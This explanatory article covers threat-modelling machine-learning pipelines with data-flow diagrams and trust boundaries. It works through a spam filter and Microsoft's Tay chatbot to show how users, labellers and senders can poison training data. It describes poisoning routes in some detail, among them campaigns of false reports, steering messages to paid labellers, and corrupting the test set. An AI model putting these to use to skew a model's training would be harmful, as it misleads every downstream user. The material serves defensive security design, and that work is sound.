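# Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries for machine-learning pipelines: tracing how users, labellers and telemetry can influence training data

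## What a data-flow diagram shows and how training data is made

A data-flow diagram shows where a system's data comes from, what handles it, where it is stored and where it goes next. Software designers have drawn these diagrams since the 1970s, and security engineers later adopted them to find where an attacker could get in. They are also useful for a machine-learning pipeline, the chain of programs and stores that turns raw records into a trained model, because outsiders supply so much of its data. Strangers write the web pages that language models learn from, mail users report spam, contractors label images for pay, and apps log users' clicks. These contributions can change what a model learns, on purpose or by accident, and the diagram helps identify who can influence it and by what path.

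### Examples, labels and preferences

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets them. Suppose a mail provider wants a spam filter. Its engineers gather old messages, called examples, and give each one a label, "spam" or "not spam", which is the answer the filter should give. In one of the simplest filters, every word has a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message to get a score *s*, then turns the score into a probability of spam, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). During training, a program goes through the examples one by one and adds η(*y* − *p*) to the weight of every word in the message, where *y* is 1 if the label is "spam" and 0 if it isn't, and η is a small step size.

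Suppose a message contains the word "invoice" and the filter gives it *p* = 0.6. A "spam" label raises the weight of "invoice" by 0.4η, and a "not spam" label lowers it by 0.6η. The update doesn't depend on who supplied the label or why. If the provider wants a paid reviewer's label to count for more than a stranger's, it has to add a multiplier to the records or a rule that drops some of them before training.

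Large language models have billions of adjustable numbers, but they go through the same cycle of guessing, comparing and adjusting. In the first and longest stage, the model guesses the next word of a text, and the right answer is the word that actually comes next. Nobody labels the text separately, so the author of a web page used in training unknowingly supplies the labels.

After this stage, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, partly on preference data, which records which of a model's answers people liked better. A person sees two answers, A and B, to the same question and picks one. In a common method, a second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of people preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). This is the spam formula with the difference between two scores in place of *s*. The developers then adjust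 the chat model towards answers that score well. Because the scoring model also rates answers that no person saw, a single pick can have effects well beyond the question it was about. The picks may come from labellers, people a company pays to attach labels or state preferences, or from ordinary users when a chat product shows two replies and asks which is better.

Once a product is live, it produces more training data every day. Some of this data consists of labels that users volunteer, such as the crowd reports they make by pressing "report spam". The rest is behavioural telemetry, the automatic record of what users do, such as clicks, accepted suggestions and deletions. Telemetry has no labels until an engineer decides what an action means. A message that someone deletes unread might be spam, or it might be a newsletter that arrived on a busy morning, so a pipeline that labels every such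 message as spam will get some of them wrong. The current filter also affects the new data, because it determines which messages reach the inbox, where people are most likely to see and report them.

### Poisoning, and influence on a single answer

Poisoning means deliberately shaping training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling* divides it into targeted attacks, which make the model misclassify particular examples, and indiscriminate attacks, which degrade the whole system. A spammer would usually prefer a targeted attack, because a filter that fails for everybody soon gets fixed.

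The same guide has a separate entry for attacks on a finished model, in which the attacker alters the query but not the training data. For example, a spammer might misspell a drug's name to get past the filter. The best-known attack of this kind on language models is prompt injection, which *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) describes as crafted input that makes the model misbehave. Like the guide, the paper lists training-data poisoning as a separate threat.

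In practice, they differ in how long the influence lasts and whom it reaches. Some cases look intermediate. *Thread*, an entry in the D3FEND catalogue from the American non-profit MITRE, covers malicious instructions that stay in a chat thread and affect the model's behaviour for the rest of it, possibly over several sessions and, where users share the thread, for several people. The entry uses the term "thread poisoning", but no training data has changed, and a new thread is unaffected. With a poisoned model, the influence is present in every conversation until someone retrains the model on clean data or goes back to an older version.

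A message that a user writes to manipulate a single reply is also stored in a log. If that log is used in the next round of training, the message becomes a training example and can influence the model's replies in other conversations.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the case people usually cite for poisoning by the public, but it is hard to classify from outside the company. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016, gave it the manner of a 19-year-old American, and promised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, as Ingram (2016) reported. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay started with anonymised public data and writing by professional comedians. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Peter Lee, the company's head of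 research, then apologised, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

Users changed what Tay said, partly by typing "repeat after me", which made Tay repeat whatever followed. Each use of the command influenced a single output, so if this was the only way users influenced Tay, no poisoning took place. But some of the offensive tweets came without the command. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. That reply could have come from something other users typed that day or, just as plausibly, from the public data Microsoft started with.

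MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes stronger claims. Its entry on Tay states that the bot used its Twitter conversations as training data, that users skewed this data with the repeat command, and that Tay then produced the language to people who had not provoked it. A later Microsoft post, *Six Security Considerations for Machine Learning Solutions*, calls the attack an early example of data poisoning, and Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* treats the conversations as training data that Microsoft crowdsourced.

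*Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, includes a sketch of how abuse from Twitter got into Tay. Adam Shostack, a security engineer known for work on threat modelling, notes beside it that the sketch is probably inaccurate, because Microsoft didn't retrain a full model each time someone mentioned the bot. This is an engineer's judgement, not an inside account, but the tweet rate supports it. At 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, Tay's traffic was about five tweets every three seconds, far too fast for full retraining in between. The rate doesn't rule out small updates of the η(*y* − *p*) kind. It also doesn't rule out that Tay, with no training at all, searched a store of users' phrases for something to say.

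Microsoft has said little that would decide between these explanations. Lee admitted to a "critical oversight" but, as PCWorld pointed out at the time, did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay had learned the phrases as well as parroting them. It is not publicly known whether the repeat command was programmed or learned. So Tay almost certainly echoed users, and their messages probably had some lasting effect on its later replies, but it is very unlikely that Tay was fully retrained on each message. Shostack's other remark, that what mattered was the lack of any "data quality process" between the public and the bot, is probably more useful to a designer.

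### The four elements and their rules

A diagram makes disputes like the one over Tay easier to discuss. Data-flow diagrams come from structured analysis, a 1970s method for describing what a system does before anyone programs it. IEEE Computer Society's *Larry L. Constantine* credits a 1974 article by Stevens, Myers and Constantine with presenting them in modern form, and Tom DeMarco's book *Structured Analysis and System Specification* (1979) described the notation that many textbooks still follow. *A Reappraisal of Structured Analysis* (1993) quotes a definition of the diagram as "a network representation of a system", which covers automated, manual and mixed systems. This suits machine learning, where the people who label data are as much a part of the system as any program.

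Practitioners of threat modelling, the methodical review of a design to find its security problems, later adopted the diagrams and added a fifth symbol for changes of trust. The symbols below are those that Hernan, Lambert and colleagues set out for Microsoft's developers in *Threat Modeling*; other authors draw some of them differently.

| Element | What it is | Symbol | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
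| External entity | A person or system outside the designer's control that sends or receives data | Rectangle | A mail user |
| Process | Work that takes in data and changes it or passes it on | Circle | The program that scores messages |
| Data store | A place where data rests | Two parallel lines | The table of spam reports |
| Data flow | Data on its way from one element to another | Arrow | A report travelling to the provider |
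| Trust boundary | A line where data passes between parties or parts that the designer trusts to different degrees | Dotted line | The edge between users' devices and the provider's servers |

Every flow must have a process on at least one end, which teaching notes from Edinburgh Napier University give as one of two rules to remember. Data can't move from a user's head to a disk unaided, as Hernan and colleagues point out. Two stores can't exchange data by themselves either. University of Minnesota's *Extra Notes on Drawing Data-Flow Diagrams* (2023) explains that a store doesn't initiate anything, so some software has to drive the access. An arrow straight from "spam reports" to "training set" breaks the rule because it leaves out the program that copies the reports. That program may well contain a selection rule, a filter or threshold that decides which records reach training, and without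 the process the diagram has nowhere to show it.

Hernan and colleagues also warn against magic sources and sinks, which are data stores that nothing writes to or nothing reads from. In their example, the first diagram of a sales-reporting system had a database that data entered and nobody read. A designer might call reading out of scope because the customer had never mentioned a reader, but they insist that it is in scope for security. The same mistake is easy to make with logs in a machine-learning product. The team that builds the chat service draws the log as the final destination of the data, and the team that trains the next model starts its diagram with a dataset that has no source. More recent advice from Microsoft is to model an AI system as it actually operates, including which outside data it takes in and what assumptions are made about trusting that data.

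Data-flow diagrams leave out order and decisions. University of Colorado's *Representing Systems With Data Flow Diagrams* compares them to a road map, which shows every possible road but no start, stop or timetable. An arrow from a log to a training program looks the same whether the program runs every second or once a year. According to the Minnesota notes, one program starting another is control flow, which belongs in the diagram only if data also passes between them. So a scheduler that only starts the training at midnight gets no arrow. These omissions keep a diagram readable, but are something of a drawback when it shows a training loop.

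### Trust boundaries and STRIDE

A trust boundary groups elements that trust each other more than they trust anything outside. A crossing is a point where a data flow passes a boundary. The Minnesota notes allow both technical and organisational reasons for a boundary, and suggest finding boundaries in an existing system by looking at where security checks are present and where they are missing. Hernan and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and practitioners disagree over where to put them.

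The analyst then checks each element of the diagram against a checklist, usually STRIDE. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* defines its six categories as spoofing (pretending to be someone or something else), tampering (changing data without authorisation), repudiation (denying responsibility for an action), information disclosure (seeing data without permission), denial of service (overwhelming the system) and elevation of privilege (having permissions one shouldn't have). Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six, flows and stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities for spoofing and repudiation.

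Poisoning fits STRIDE awkwardly. A spammer who breaks into the table of reports and edits it is tampering, and one who runs a thousand false accounts is arguably spoofing. But a real customer who falsely reports a rival's newsletter as spam has permission to report it, isn't impersonating anyone and may openly admit to it. None of the six STRIDE categories quite covers a false label from a genuine user. Jedrzejewski and colleagues, who also begin with a data-flow diagram, plan to use lists of AI-specific threats such as ATLAS as well as STRIDE.

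### A chat service in four elements

A training loop can fit in a very small diagram. Take a user (an external entity), a chat service (a process), a log (a data store) and a training job (another process, which produces new versions of the model). The flows are these:

- The user sends a message to the chat service, and the chat service sends back a reply.
- The chat service writes the message and the reply to the log.
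- The training job reads the log.
- The training job passes a new version of the model to the chat service.

Every flow touches a process, as the rule requires. One trust boundary separates the user from the other three elements, and the message and the reply both cross it. An unbroken chain of flows runs from the user to the chat service, then to the log and the training job. This chain is a route, meaning a way for an external entity to reach the training data. The message crosses a boundary only on the first step. Unless the chat service records who sent it, the training job cannot distinguish a stranger's text from a colleague's test message.

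Without the flow from the log to the training job, a user of this service could still provoke a bad reply but could not poison the model. If Tay looked up old messages to compose its answers, its diagram would have an arrow from the log back to the chat service, with no training job between them. If Tay only repeated users' messages back to them, the log would not affect its replies.

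## Drawing the training, serving and monitoring parts

The chat service had one log and one training job, but most production systems have several data stores feeding the training job, often each run by a different team. A designer who draws only the parts that come to mind will probably leave some out. In *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) advises organisations to find out where their data originated and how people collected and transformed it. It also warns that some pipelines, by design, give malicious people legitimate access to the training data.

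The mail provider's spam filter is a pipeline of this kind, because anyone with an account can report a message. Every night the provider retrains the filter on:

- 1,600,000 labels that a program infers from users' behaviour, with a training weight of 0.25 each
- 400,000 crowd reports, with a training weight of 1 each
- 20,000 labels from 50 paid labellers, with a training weight of 10 each

The training weight *w* multiplies a label's step, so η(*y* − *p*) becomes *w*η(*y* − *p*). A paid label therefore moves the filter 40 times as far as an inferred label on the same message. The training set's total weight is 400,000 + 400,000 + 200,000 = 1,000,000.

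### Working back from the training job

The first pass goes against the arrows:

1. Draw the training job and every store it reads.
2. For each store, draw every process that writes to it.
3. For each of these processes, draw everything it takes in.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each chain ends at an external entity or returns to an element already on the page.

The provider's training job reads a single store, the training set. One process writes to that store, a training-set builder that collects the labels, matches them to messages and attaches the weights. One of its inputs is the table of crowd reports. The mail service, the program that runs people's mailboxes, adds a row to that table when a user presses "report spam" or, for a message in the spam folder, "not spam". This chain ends with users because they are outside the provider's control. The paid labels trace back through a labelling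 tool to the labellers, and the inferred labels trace back through an event log to users.

The builder also reads the text of the messages from the message store, which the spam filter fills with the mail it receives. So mail senders, including spammers, write the content of every training example, no matter who labels it, and a designer who considered only labels would miss them.

Taking the list of a store's writers from its access permissions is safer than relying on memory, because old import jobs and one-off repair scripts that can write to the store are easy to forget. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out in *Threat Modeling for AI* that training typically only needs to read the dataset. If the training job's account can also write to it, the job belongs on the list of writers.

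Selection rules need their own circles because outsiders can sometimes influence what a rule selects. Suppose the labelling tool shows labellers the messages whose classification is least certain, those with *p* close to 0.5, which is a common way to reduce the number of labels needed. A sender can then get messages to a labeller by writing ones that the filter scores near 0.5, and the labeller's label has a training weight of 10.

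Programs that turn behaviour into labels or scores also need their own circles. In the spam filter, label inference labels a message "spam" if the user deletes it unread. In a chat product or coding assistant, a reward calculation might turn a thumbs-up or an accepted suggestion into a number that the model is trained to increase. Changing either rule changes what the model learns from the same log.

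Labellers belong outside the system as external entities, even if they work in the provider's building, because the designer doesn't control which answer they pick. Companies that supply labellers, datasets or ready-trained models also belong outside the system.

### Following the deployed model forward

The backward pass depends on the training team knowing its own inputs. A second pass starts at the deployed model and follows the arrows forward. The designer traces where the model's outputs go, what people do with them, and which logs, feedback buttons and telemetry record those actions. For each log, the designer then asks who reads it, including teams that have nothing to do with the product. The most valuable finding is probably a log that is used for training but that the first pass missed.

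In the spam filter, the two passes meet at the mail service and form a loop. The filter puts a message in the inbox or the spam folder, the user reacts to it there, and the reaction goes into the event log or the report table, both already found in the first pass.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, drew a decision system of this sort twice. The first drawing runs in one direction, from picking a person out of the population to making a decision about them. The second adds return arrows from the decision to five earlier parts of the system:

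- **Sampling.** Speech recognisers work less well for non-native speakers, who may give up on them, and later recordings then come mostly from native speakers.
- **The individual.** News recommendations can shift a reader's opinions.
- **Features, the things the system measures.** The time a person spends on an article depends on whether the system recommended it.
- **The outcome.** A lender that charges a risky customer more interest makes default more likely.
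- **The model's training data.** A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

The spam filter has at least the last two. People delete messages unread partly because they are in the spam folder, and label inference then counts the deletions as evidence of spam. The filter also gets few corrections for the good mail it puts there. Both effects follow the same arrows on a data-flow diagram, from the filter through the message store and the mail service to the user and back to the logs. The diagram can show that this path exists, but a designer has to write down the effects.

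Pagan and colleagues also define adversarial feedback loops, in which the people affected by a decision react strategically. Of the 24 papers they reviewed, they list none with an adversarial loop through the training data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) restates their classification in a table and lists one. Both surveys draw on fairness research, so the low counts reflect that field's interests more than how often people try to influence training data this way.

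Some return flows pass outside the product. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) lists "looping" among 78 risks and repeats a rumour that Google Translate, in its early days, learned from web pages it had translated itself. A diagram of that system would show the web as an external entity with arrows in both directions.

### Monitoring, tests and launch decisions

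The third pass adds the parts that decide when to train and which model to release. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) compares research pipelines with production ones, using the platforms of Uber and Google as references. Production pipelines typically include continuous retraining, performance monitoring, a model registry and trials on live data, which research pipelines lack. A data scientist's notebook is therefore a poor basis for the diagram. The paper's list of 15 components, from the data lake to the performance monitor, is useful for checking a first draft.

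A monitor commonly checks for drift, a change over time in the data or in what counts as a right answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that monitoring results also inform data collection and retraining, so a drift alarm should usually have an outgoing arrow on the diagram. At the mail provider, a monitor counts complaints users send through a help page and starts retraining early if the count rises sharply.

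The link from the provider's monitor to the training-set builder is awkward to draw, because a program that only starts another program gets no arrow. But here outsiders can trigger the start. The monitor also passes the builder a cut-off time for how recent the records should be, so data does flow and the arrow is legitimate. Where a trigger carries no data, a dashed arrow with a note seems better than following the notation strictly.

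The launch check tests each new filter and determines whether it is released. A decision like this is a process in the diagram, even if a person makes it in a meeting. The check reads a test set, and the designer should trace that store back in the same way as the training set.

The diagram shows a flaw in how the spam filter is tested, because the test set comes from the same crowd reports as part of the training data. Suppose the test set has 10,000 reports held out of training, and 100 of them come from a campaign of false reports against a newsletter. Those 100 count as correct for a filter that has learned to block the newsletter and as errors for one that still delivers it. If the two filters do equally well on the other 9,900, the poisoned one scores one percentage point higher, so it does better in the launch check. Keeping test reports out of training doesn't help, because the campaign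 supplies reports to both sets. The provider would do better to test on a random sample of mail, labelled by people whose work is never used in training.

### The finished diagram

The three passes give 3 external entities (mail senders, mail users and paid labellers), 9 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows. Every flow starts or ends at a process, so a table of processes covers all the flows.

| Process | Takes in | Passes on |
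|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Messages from mail senders; approved filter from the launch check | Messages with scores and folders, to the message store |
| Mail service | Messages from the message store; clicks, reports and complaints from mail users | Mailbox contents, to mail users; opens and deletions, to the event log; reports, to the crowd-report table; complaints, to the complaint monitor |
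| Label inference | Opens and deletions from the event log | Inferred labels, to the training-set builder |
| Labelling tool | Selected messages from the message store; labels from paid labellers | Messages, to paid labellers; labels, to the paid-label table |
| Training-set builder | Inferred labels; crowd reports; paid labels; text from the message store; early-run requests from the complaint monitor | Weighted examples, to the training set |
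| Training job | Weighted examples from the training set | New filter, to the model registry |
| Test-set sampler | Crowd reports; text from the message store | Labelled messages, to the test set |
| Launch check | Labelled messages from the test set; new filter from the model registry | Approved filter, to the spam filter |
| Complaint monitor | Complaints from the mail service | Early-run requests with a cut-off time, to the training-set builder |

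### What to write on each flow

For flows that end in training, it helps to write down who sets the content, who sets the label, how many records there are, what weight they get, and how long they take to reach training. An arrow marked only "labels" is of little use to someone estimating an outsider's influence.

| Flow into training | Who sets the content | Who sets the label | Records per run | Weight each | Longest usual delay |
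|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred labels | Mail sender | Mail user, through the label-inference rule | 1,600,000 | 0.25 | 1 day |
| Crowd reports | Mail sender | Mail user | 400,000 | 1 | 1 day |
| Paid labels | Mail sender | Paid labeller | 20,000 | 10 | 2 days |

Content and label need separate entries because an attacker may control only one of them. A spammer who wants the filter to treat "invoice" as harmless needs messages containing the word to be labelled "not spam". The spammer can send the messages and, with a few mail accounts, supply some of the labels as well.

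Engineers use volume and weight to estimate how much each route can change the model. McGraw and colleagues advise them to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker can control, which they can't work out from an unmarked arrow. The delay is the time the provider has to notice a problem before the filter learns from it, and an early run can cut it to hours.

Noting what an outsider can read also helps. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use "contribute" for the ability to add data to something without reading it, and call this capability uniquely common, and devastating, in AI. Mail users can contribute to the crowd-report table in this sense. They can add rows but can't see anyone else's, so an attacker would have to guess how many honest reports they need to outweigh.

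### One diagram or several, drawn or written in code

A page with 19 elements and 27 arrows is about as much as most people can follow. Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* suggests one diagram for a simple system and several for others. The usual method is to draw an overview first, then expand each process into its own diagram, with the same flows entering and leaving the process at both levels.

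If the overview has one circle called "mail platform", with arrows to and from the users, it hides all the training, and reviewers who see only the overview won't know that a report can change the filter. The overview should keep at least the training job, its stores and the deployed model separate, even if it merges everything else.

A designer can also describe the system in code and let a program draw it. pytm, an open-source Python tool whose version 1.4.1 came out in November 2026, produces data-flow diagrams and a list of relevant threats from a short script. Part of the spam filter would look like this:

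```python
from pytm import TM, Boundary, Actor, Process, Datastore, Dataflow

tm = TM("Spam filter")
provider = Boundary("Provider")

user = Actor("Mail user")
service = Process("Mail service")
service.inBoundary = provider
reports = Datastore("Crowd reports")
reports.inBoundary = provider

press = Dataflow(user, service, "Press of 'report spam'")
press.description = "Content: sender. Label: user. 400,000 a run, weight 1."
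save = Dataflow(service, reports, "Crowd report")

tm.process()
```

Engineers can review changes to such a file alongside changes to the product. The tool can draw only chosen levels and warn when the script is much older than the code it describes. Its built-in threats include training-data poisoning, and users can supply their own rules, for example to flag any flow that enters the provider's boundary. The documented rules cover only one element or flow and its immediate neighbours, but a route may be six flows long. Someone would have to write a small program to follow the arrows, which is easy enough once the arrows exist as data. pytm executes the conditions in its threats file as code, so anyone who can edit that file can run commands on the analyst's machine.

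Fewer people can check a diagram written as code. The manager of the labelling team may know that labellers share accounts on busy days, and is much more likely to mention it at a whiteboard than in a review of Python. A sensible compromise is to draw the first version by hand with everyone in the room, then move it into code.

### What the notation leaves out

In *Security Threat Modeling*, Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020) argue that data-flow diagrams aren't enough for systematic threat modelling. They say the diagrams have a simple notation, let modellers add detail gradually and don't depend on any particular technology. They then describe four shortcomings, using a hospital information system as their example.

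Data-flow diagrams have no symbols for countermeasures or for assumptions about the attacker, but a designer can add these as notes. For example, the designer of the spam filter can write "limits reports per account" beside the mail service. People also use the trust boundary to mean several different things. Notes on individual lines can't fix that, so the boundary needs an agreed definition.

A data-flow diagram shows data elements only as labels on arrows. In the hospital diagram, a reader can't tell whether the "health data" on one flow is the same as the "health data" on the next, which data is sensitive, or whether a program will treat it as data or as code. Annotating the diagram fixes most of this, provided the same data keeps the same name throughout. The distinction between data and code matters especially in machine learning, because stored reports later change how a program behaves.

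**Abstraction levels.** A diagram shows one layer of a system and leaves out the lower layers that layer depends on. Sion and colleagues give the example of a flow marked "encrypted" whose protection comes from a lower layer not shown in the diagram, and they say the marking isn't sufficient. The spam filter similarly depends on its sign-up system. Giving each report a weight of 1 makes sense only if one person can't easily open ten thousand accounts, and none of the 27 flows shows whether that is so. A note can record the assumption, but someone still has to examine sign-up separately.

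**Deployment information.** The diagram doesn't show which machines or companies run each process. For most learning systems, the most useful deployment fact to add is probably the operator's name, written next to each circle. A full account of hosts and networks would clutter the drawing and is better kept in a separate document.

Sion and colleagues want a dedicated modelling language that can represent all of this, though they accept that a richer language is harder to adopt. In a reply, *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog recommends the paper but objects to the word "enough", because organisations need different things from a diagram. Microsoft's experience is some evidence for simplicity. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* draws on about a decade of threat modelling at the company and describes a method that people without security expertise can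 use, centred on data-flow diagrams.

The case for simple diagrams seems even stronger for learning systems, because knowledge of the flows is spread across support staff, labelling managers, data scientists and lawyers, who need to be able to read a diagram to notice that an arrow is missing. But Sion and colleagues are right that details left out of the diagram may exist only in people's heads unless they are recorded elsewhere. Keeping the symbols simple and putting the details in tables gives most of the benefits of both simple and detailed diagrams.

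### Three published diagrams

Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), drew a hospital system in which sensors send patients' blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen readings to a central program, and a model makes predictions from them. Their diagram has 2 external entities, 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 flows. An earlier study had drawn the model as an external entity. STRIDE considers only spoofing and repudiation for external entities, so an analyst would never ask who could tamper with the model. Jaal and Bahsi drew the model registry as a data store instead, and the four experts they consulted agreed. However, their registry also answers queries with predictions, which a data store can't do, so the diagram is missing a serving process.

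Jaal and Bahsi leave labellers out of the diagram to keep the case study simple, though they acknowledge that human experts may label the data and that this creates further openings for attack. The diagram does show a path from patients' readings to training, through the central program. But none of the nine flows Jaal and Bahsi describe among the learning parts carries the monitor's findings back to data preparation or training, so a reader can't see what happens when performance drops. The monitor also gets its reference labels from the process that prepares the training data, which is much the same flaw as in the spam filter's test set.

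In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a smaller diagram of a pedestrian detector for vehicles, with 2 external entities, 4 processes, 3 stores and 7 flows. One external entity supplies images and the other supplies ready-trained models. The diagram has no labellers because a model that links images with language generates the labels. The supplier of that model in effect replaces the labellers, and the people whose pictures and captions trained it are outside the diagram. Zhang and colleagues call for retraining when a monitor detects drift, and for checking the new data for poisoning. But their threat analysis of the diagram covers only the flow of data from the image source to the detector. It omits the path from vehicles on the road back into training, even though retraining after drift would presumably use images from those vehicles.

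Husky AI is a hobby project that recognises pictures of huskies, using training pictures from the Bing search engine. *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a 2020 blog post from Embrace The Red, describes diagramming it in Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, which suggested 96 threats, many of them repetitive. The published list of significant threats includes an attacker altering pictures on their way from Bing or on disk. It also includes tampering with the test set, but only by someone who has broken into the machine. The post treats the pictures as untrusted because a malformed file could exploit the image-processing code. However, the list omits the people who put pictures on the web, who could mislead the model without breaking into anything.

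This small project has the clearest record of the three on users, though. The list includes the threat of an attacker uploading many wrongly labelled pictures, marked as not applicable because Husky AI doesn't learn from uploads and holds them in memory only briefly. If the project started keeping uploads and training on them, that entry would have to change, and the diagram would need a new store with an arrow to the training job.

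## Deciding where the trust boundaries go

The spam filter diagram still needs trust boundaries. The obvious one surrounds everything the provider runs, as in the pytm script, and leaves mail senders, mail users and paid labellers outside. That boundary is correct, but if it is the only one, a reviewer will probably conclude that all 7 data stores inside it are safe to train on.

### Why the edge of the network isn't enough

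Security engineers usually think of trust boundaries in terms of machines and networks. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives examples such as the boundary between the public internet and a private network. Calls across such a boundary often need authentication, to establish who is calling, and authorisation, to establish what the caller may do.

Suppose a spammer opens a mail account, sends an advert to it and presses "not spam". The mail service confirms that the user is signed in and that the message is in the account's mailbox, then adds a row to the crowd-report table. Keeping the table on an encrypted server that only four engineers can log in to would stop other people from changing the row later, but the row already contains the label the spammer chose.

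Placing a trust boundary wherever a system has security controls, as the security consultancy Trail of Bits (2025) does, would also miss the problem. The mail provider has no control that checks whether a report is honest, so this method would produce no boundary there. It is still a good way to record the controls that exist.

### Three questions about each record

For training data, a more useful test is to take a typical record from each source and ask who decided its content, who decided its label, and who decided whether it exists. If any of the answers is an outsider, the record comes from across a trust boundary, wherever the server is. In the spam filter, outsiders supply all the content and labels, and they also affect which records exist:

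| Record | Who decides whether it exists |
|---|---|
| Crowd report | Mail user, by pressing the button |
| Inferred label | Mail user, by opening or deleting the message |
| Paid label | The labelling tool, whose choice senders can influence |

Existence is the easiest of the three to forget. Even if a paid labeller gets every label right, senders can still influence which messages the labeller sees by aiming for scores near 0.5. *Trident* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, applies the same reasoning to an email search. Changing the body of an email can change which email the search finds, so the system at first treats even the sender's address in the result as untrusted.

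The test adds a second trust boundary to the spam filter's diagram, inside the provider's network, between the training-set builder and the stores it reads. When a user presses "not spam", that input crosses both boundaries. Being signed in is a good enough reason for the mail service, at the outer boundary, to let users move messages out of their own spam folders, but it is a poor reason for the builder, at the inner boundary, to let the press change the filter for every other customer.

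### Microsoft's guidance and Shostack's reply

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) told Microsoft's developers to change how they view trust boundaries and assume that both the training data and whoever supplies it have been compromised. It called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or stop it and many teams trained on unvetted public data.

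One of the guide's examples is a company that collects oil-futures prices from a well-known, trusted website to train its models. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the prices. The attacker doesn't touch the company's servers, and the data still arrives from the usual address in the usual format. The guide also lists questions for a security review, including who can contribute to the training data and how the team would attack its own sources to harm a competitor.

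In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack was puzzled by the idea that this advice was a change. Shostack read it as a reminder to consider where training data comes from and to notice the explicit trust boundaries there, which would mean an analyst only has to keep track of all the boundaries. Shostack suggested that the question "are you training from user-supplied inputs?" could be restated as whether the team had drawn a data-flow diagram that includes its training data.

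The same post shows how a diagram can clarify what access an attack requires. A companion Microsoft document described adding noise to an X-ray image to change a model's diagnosis as an attack that required no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need permission to write the altered image back to the clinical store. A sketch of the spam filter shows that an attacker there needs no special privileges, because every user has permission to press the button.

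Marshall and colleagues and Shostack would probably draw the trust boundaries in the same places, so their disagreement matters mostly for what happens after data crosses them. A team that treats these as ordinary boundaries might check the data at each crossing and then trust whatever passes. If it instead assumes compromise, it expects some poisoned records to pass the checks, since a false spam report looks just like an honest one. It then also needs ways to find and remove bad records later and return to an older model. Shostack seems right about where the boundaries go, but assuming compromise is still useful because it keeps a team from relying entirely on the checks.

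Shostack also objected that the guide's emphasis on review questions implies that a security adviser arrives just before launch. Asking earlier takes less work, and Shostack added a question to ask at that stage: "What will you do to onboard each new data source?" For instance, if the mail provider plans to buy lists of phishing messages from a bank, it should add the bank to the diagram as an external entity before the first file arrives.

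In a February 2026 post on its secure development process, Microsoft used stronger language but said less about training. It argued that AI systems "collapse" the clear trust boundaries of conventional software. This fairly describes a chat model that reads its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and also a trained model, whose weights don't keep different people's contributions separate. But in the training pipeline, the crowd reports and the paid labels are still in separate tables, so the provider can still treat them differently.

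The post also calls for protecting training data as strongly as source code. Access controls are easier to match than code review. Software companies have someone read a stranger's code before accepting it, but nobody reads most of the 2,020,000 records that the mail provider takes in every night.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, from the same month, tells teams to start by mapping where untrusted data enters. It then treats every boundary where outside data can influence "prompts, memory, or actions" as high-risk, but does not mention training data there. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* asks teams to document data flows and trust boundaries during design, and still links to the 2019 guide, which is more useful for a training pipeline.

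### What the line stands for

Sion and colleagues found three meanings of "trust boundary": a difference in trust, an assumption about what an attacker can do, and information about where the software runs. The Shostack + Friends Blog added a fourth, the separation of principals by some control. A principal is a person or program that acts in its own right, such as a mail user or the mail service. One answer in *What makes trust boundaries a challenging concept?*, a discussion among practitioners, defines a boundary as "where principals can interact".

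That answer suits training data better than the definition that includes a control, because it covers crossings that nobody guards yet. Shostack makes a similar point about companies in *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Microsoft has used "security boundary" to mean a trust boundary that it has defended robustly for a long time. Shostack dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once a company commits to defending it.

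Shostack dropped the word "trust" for the 2026 edition of a book on threat modelling because some learners got stuck on what it meant. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)* explains that people use "boundary" for a place, for the policy that should apply there, and for the technical system that enforces the policy. Writing all three beside the line helps. For the spam filter's inner line, the place is the flow from the crowd-report table to the training-set builder. The policy might be that no one person should noticeably change the filter for everyone else. The provider has nothing that enforces this, so the note for the technical system should read "none".

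### The least trustworthy input

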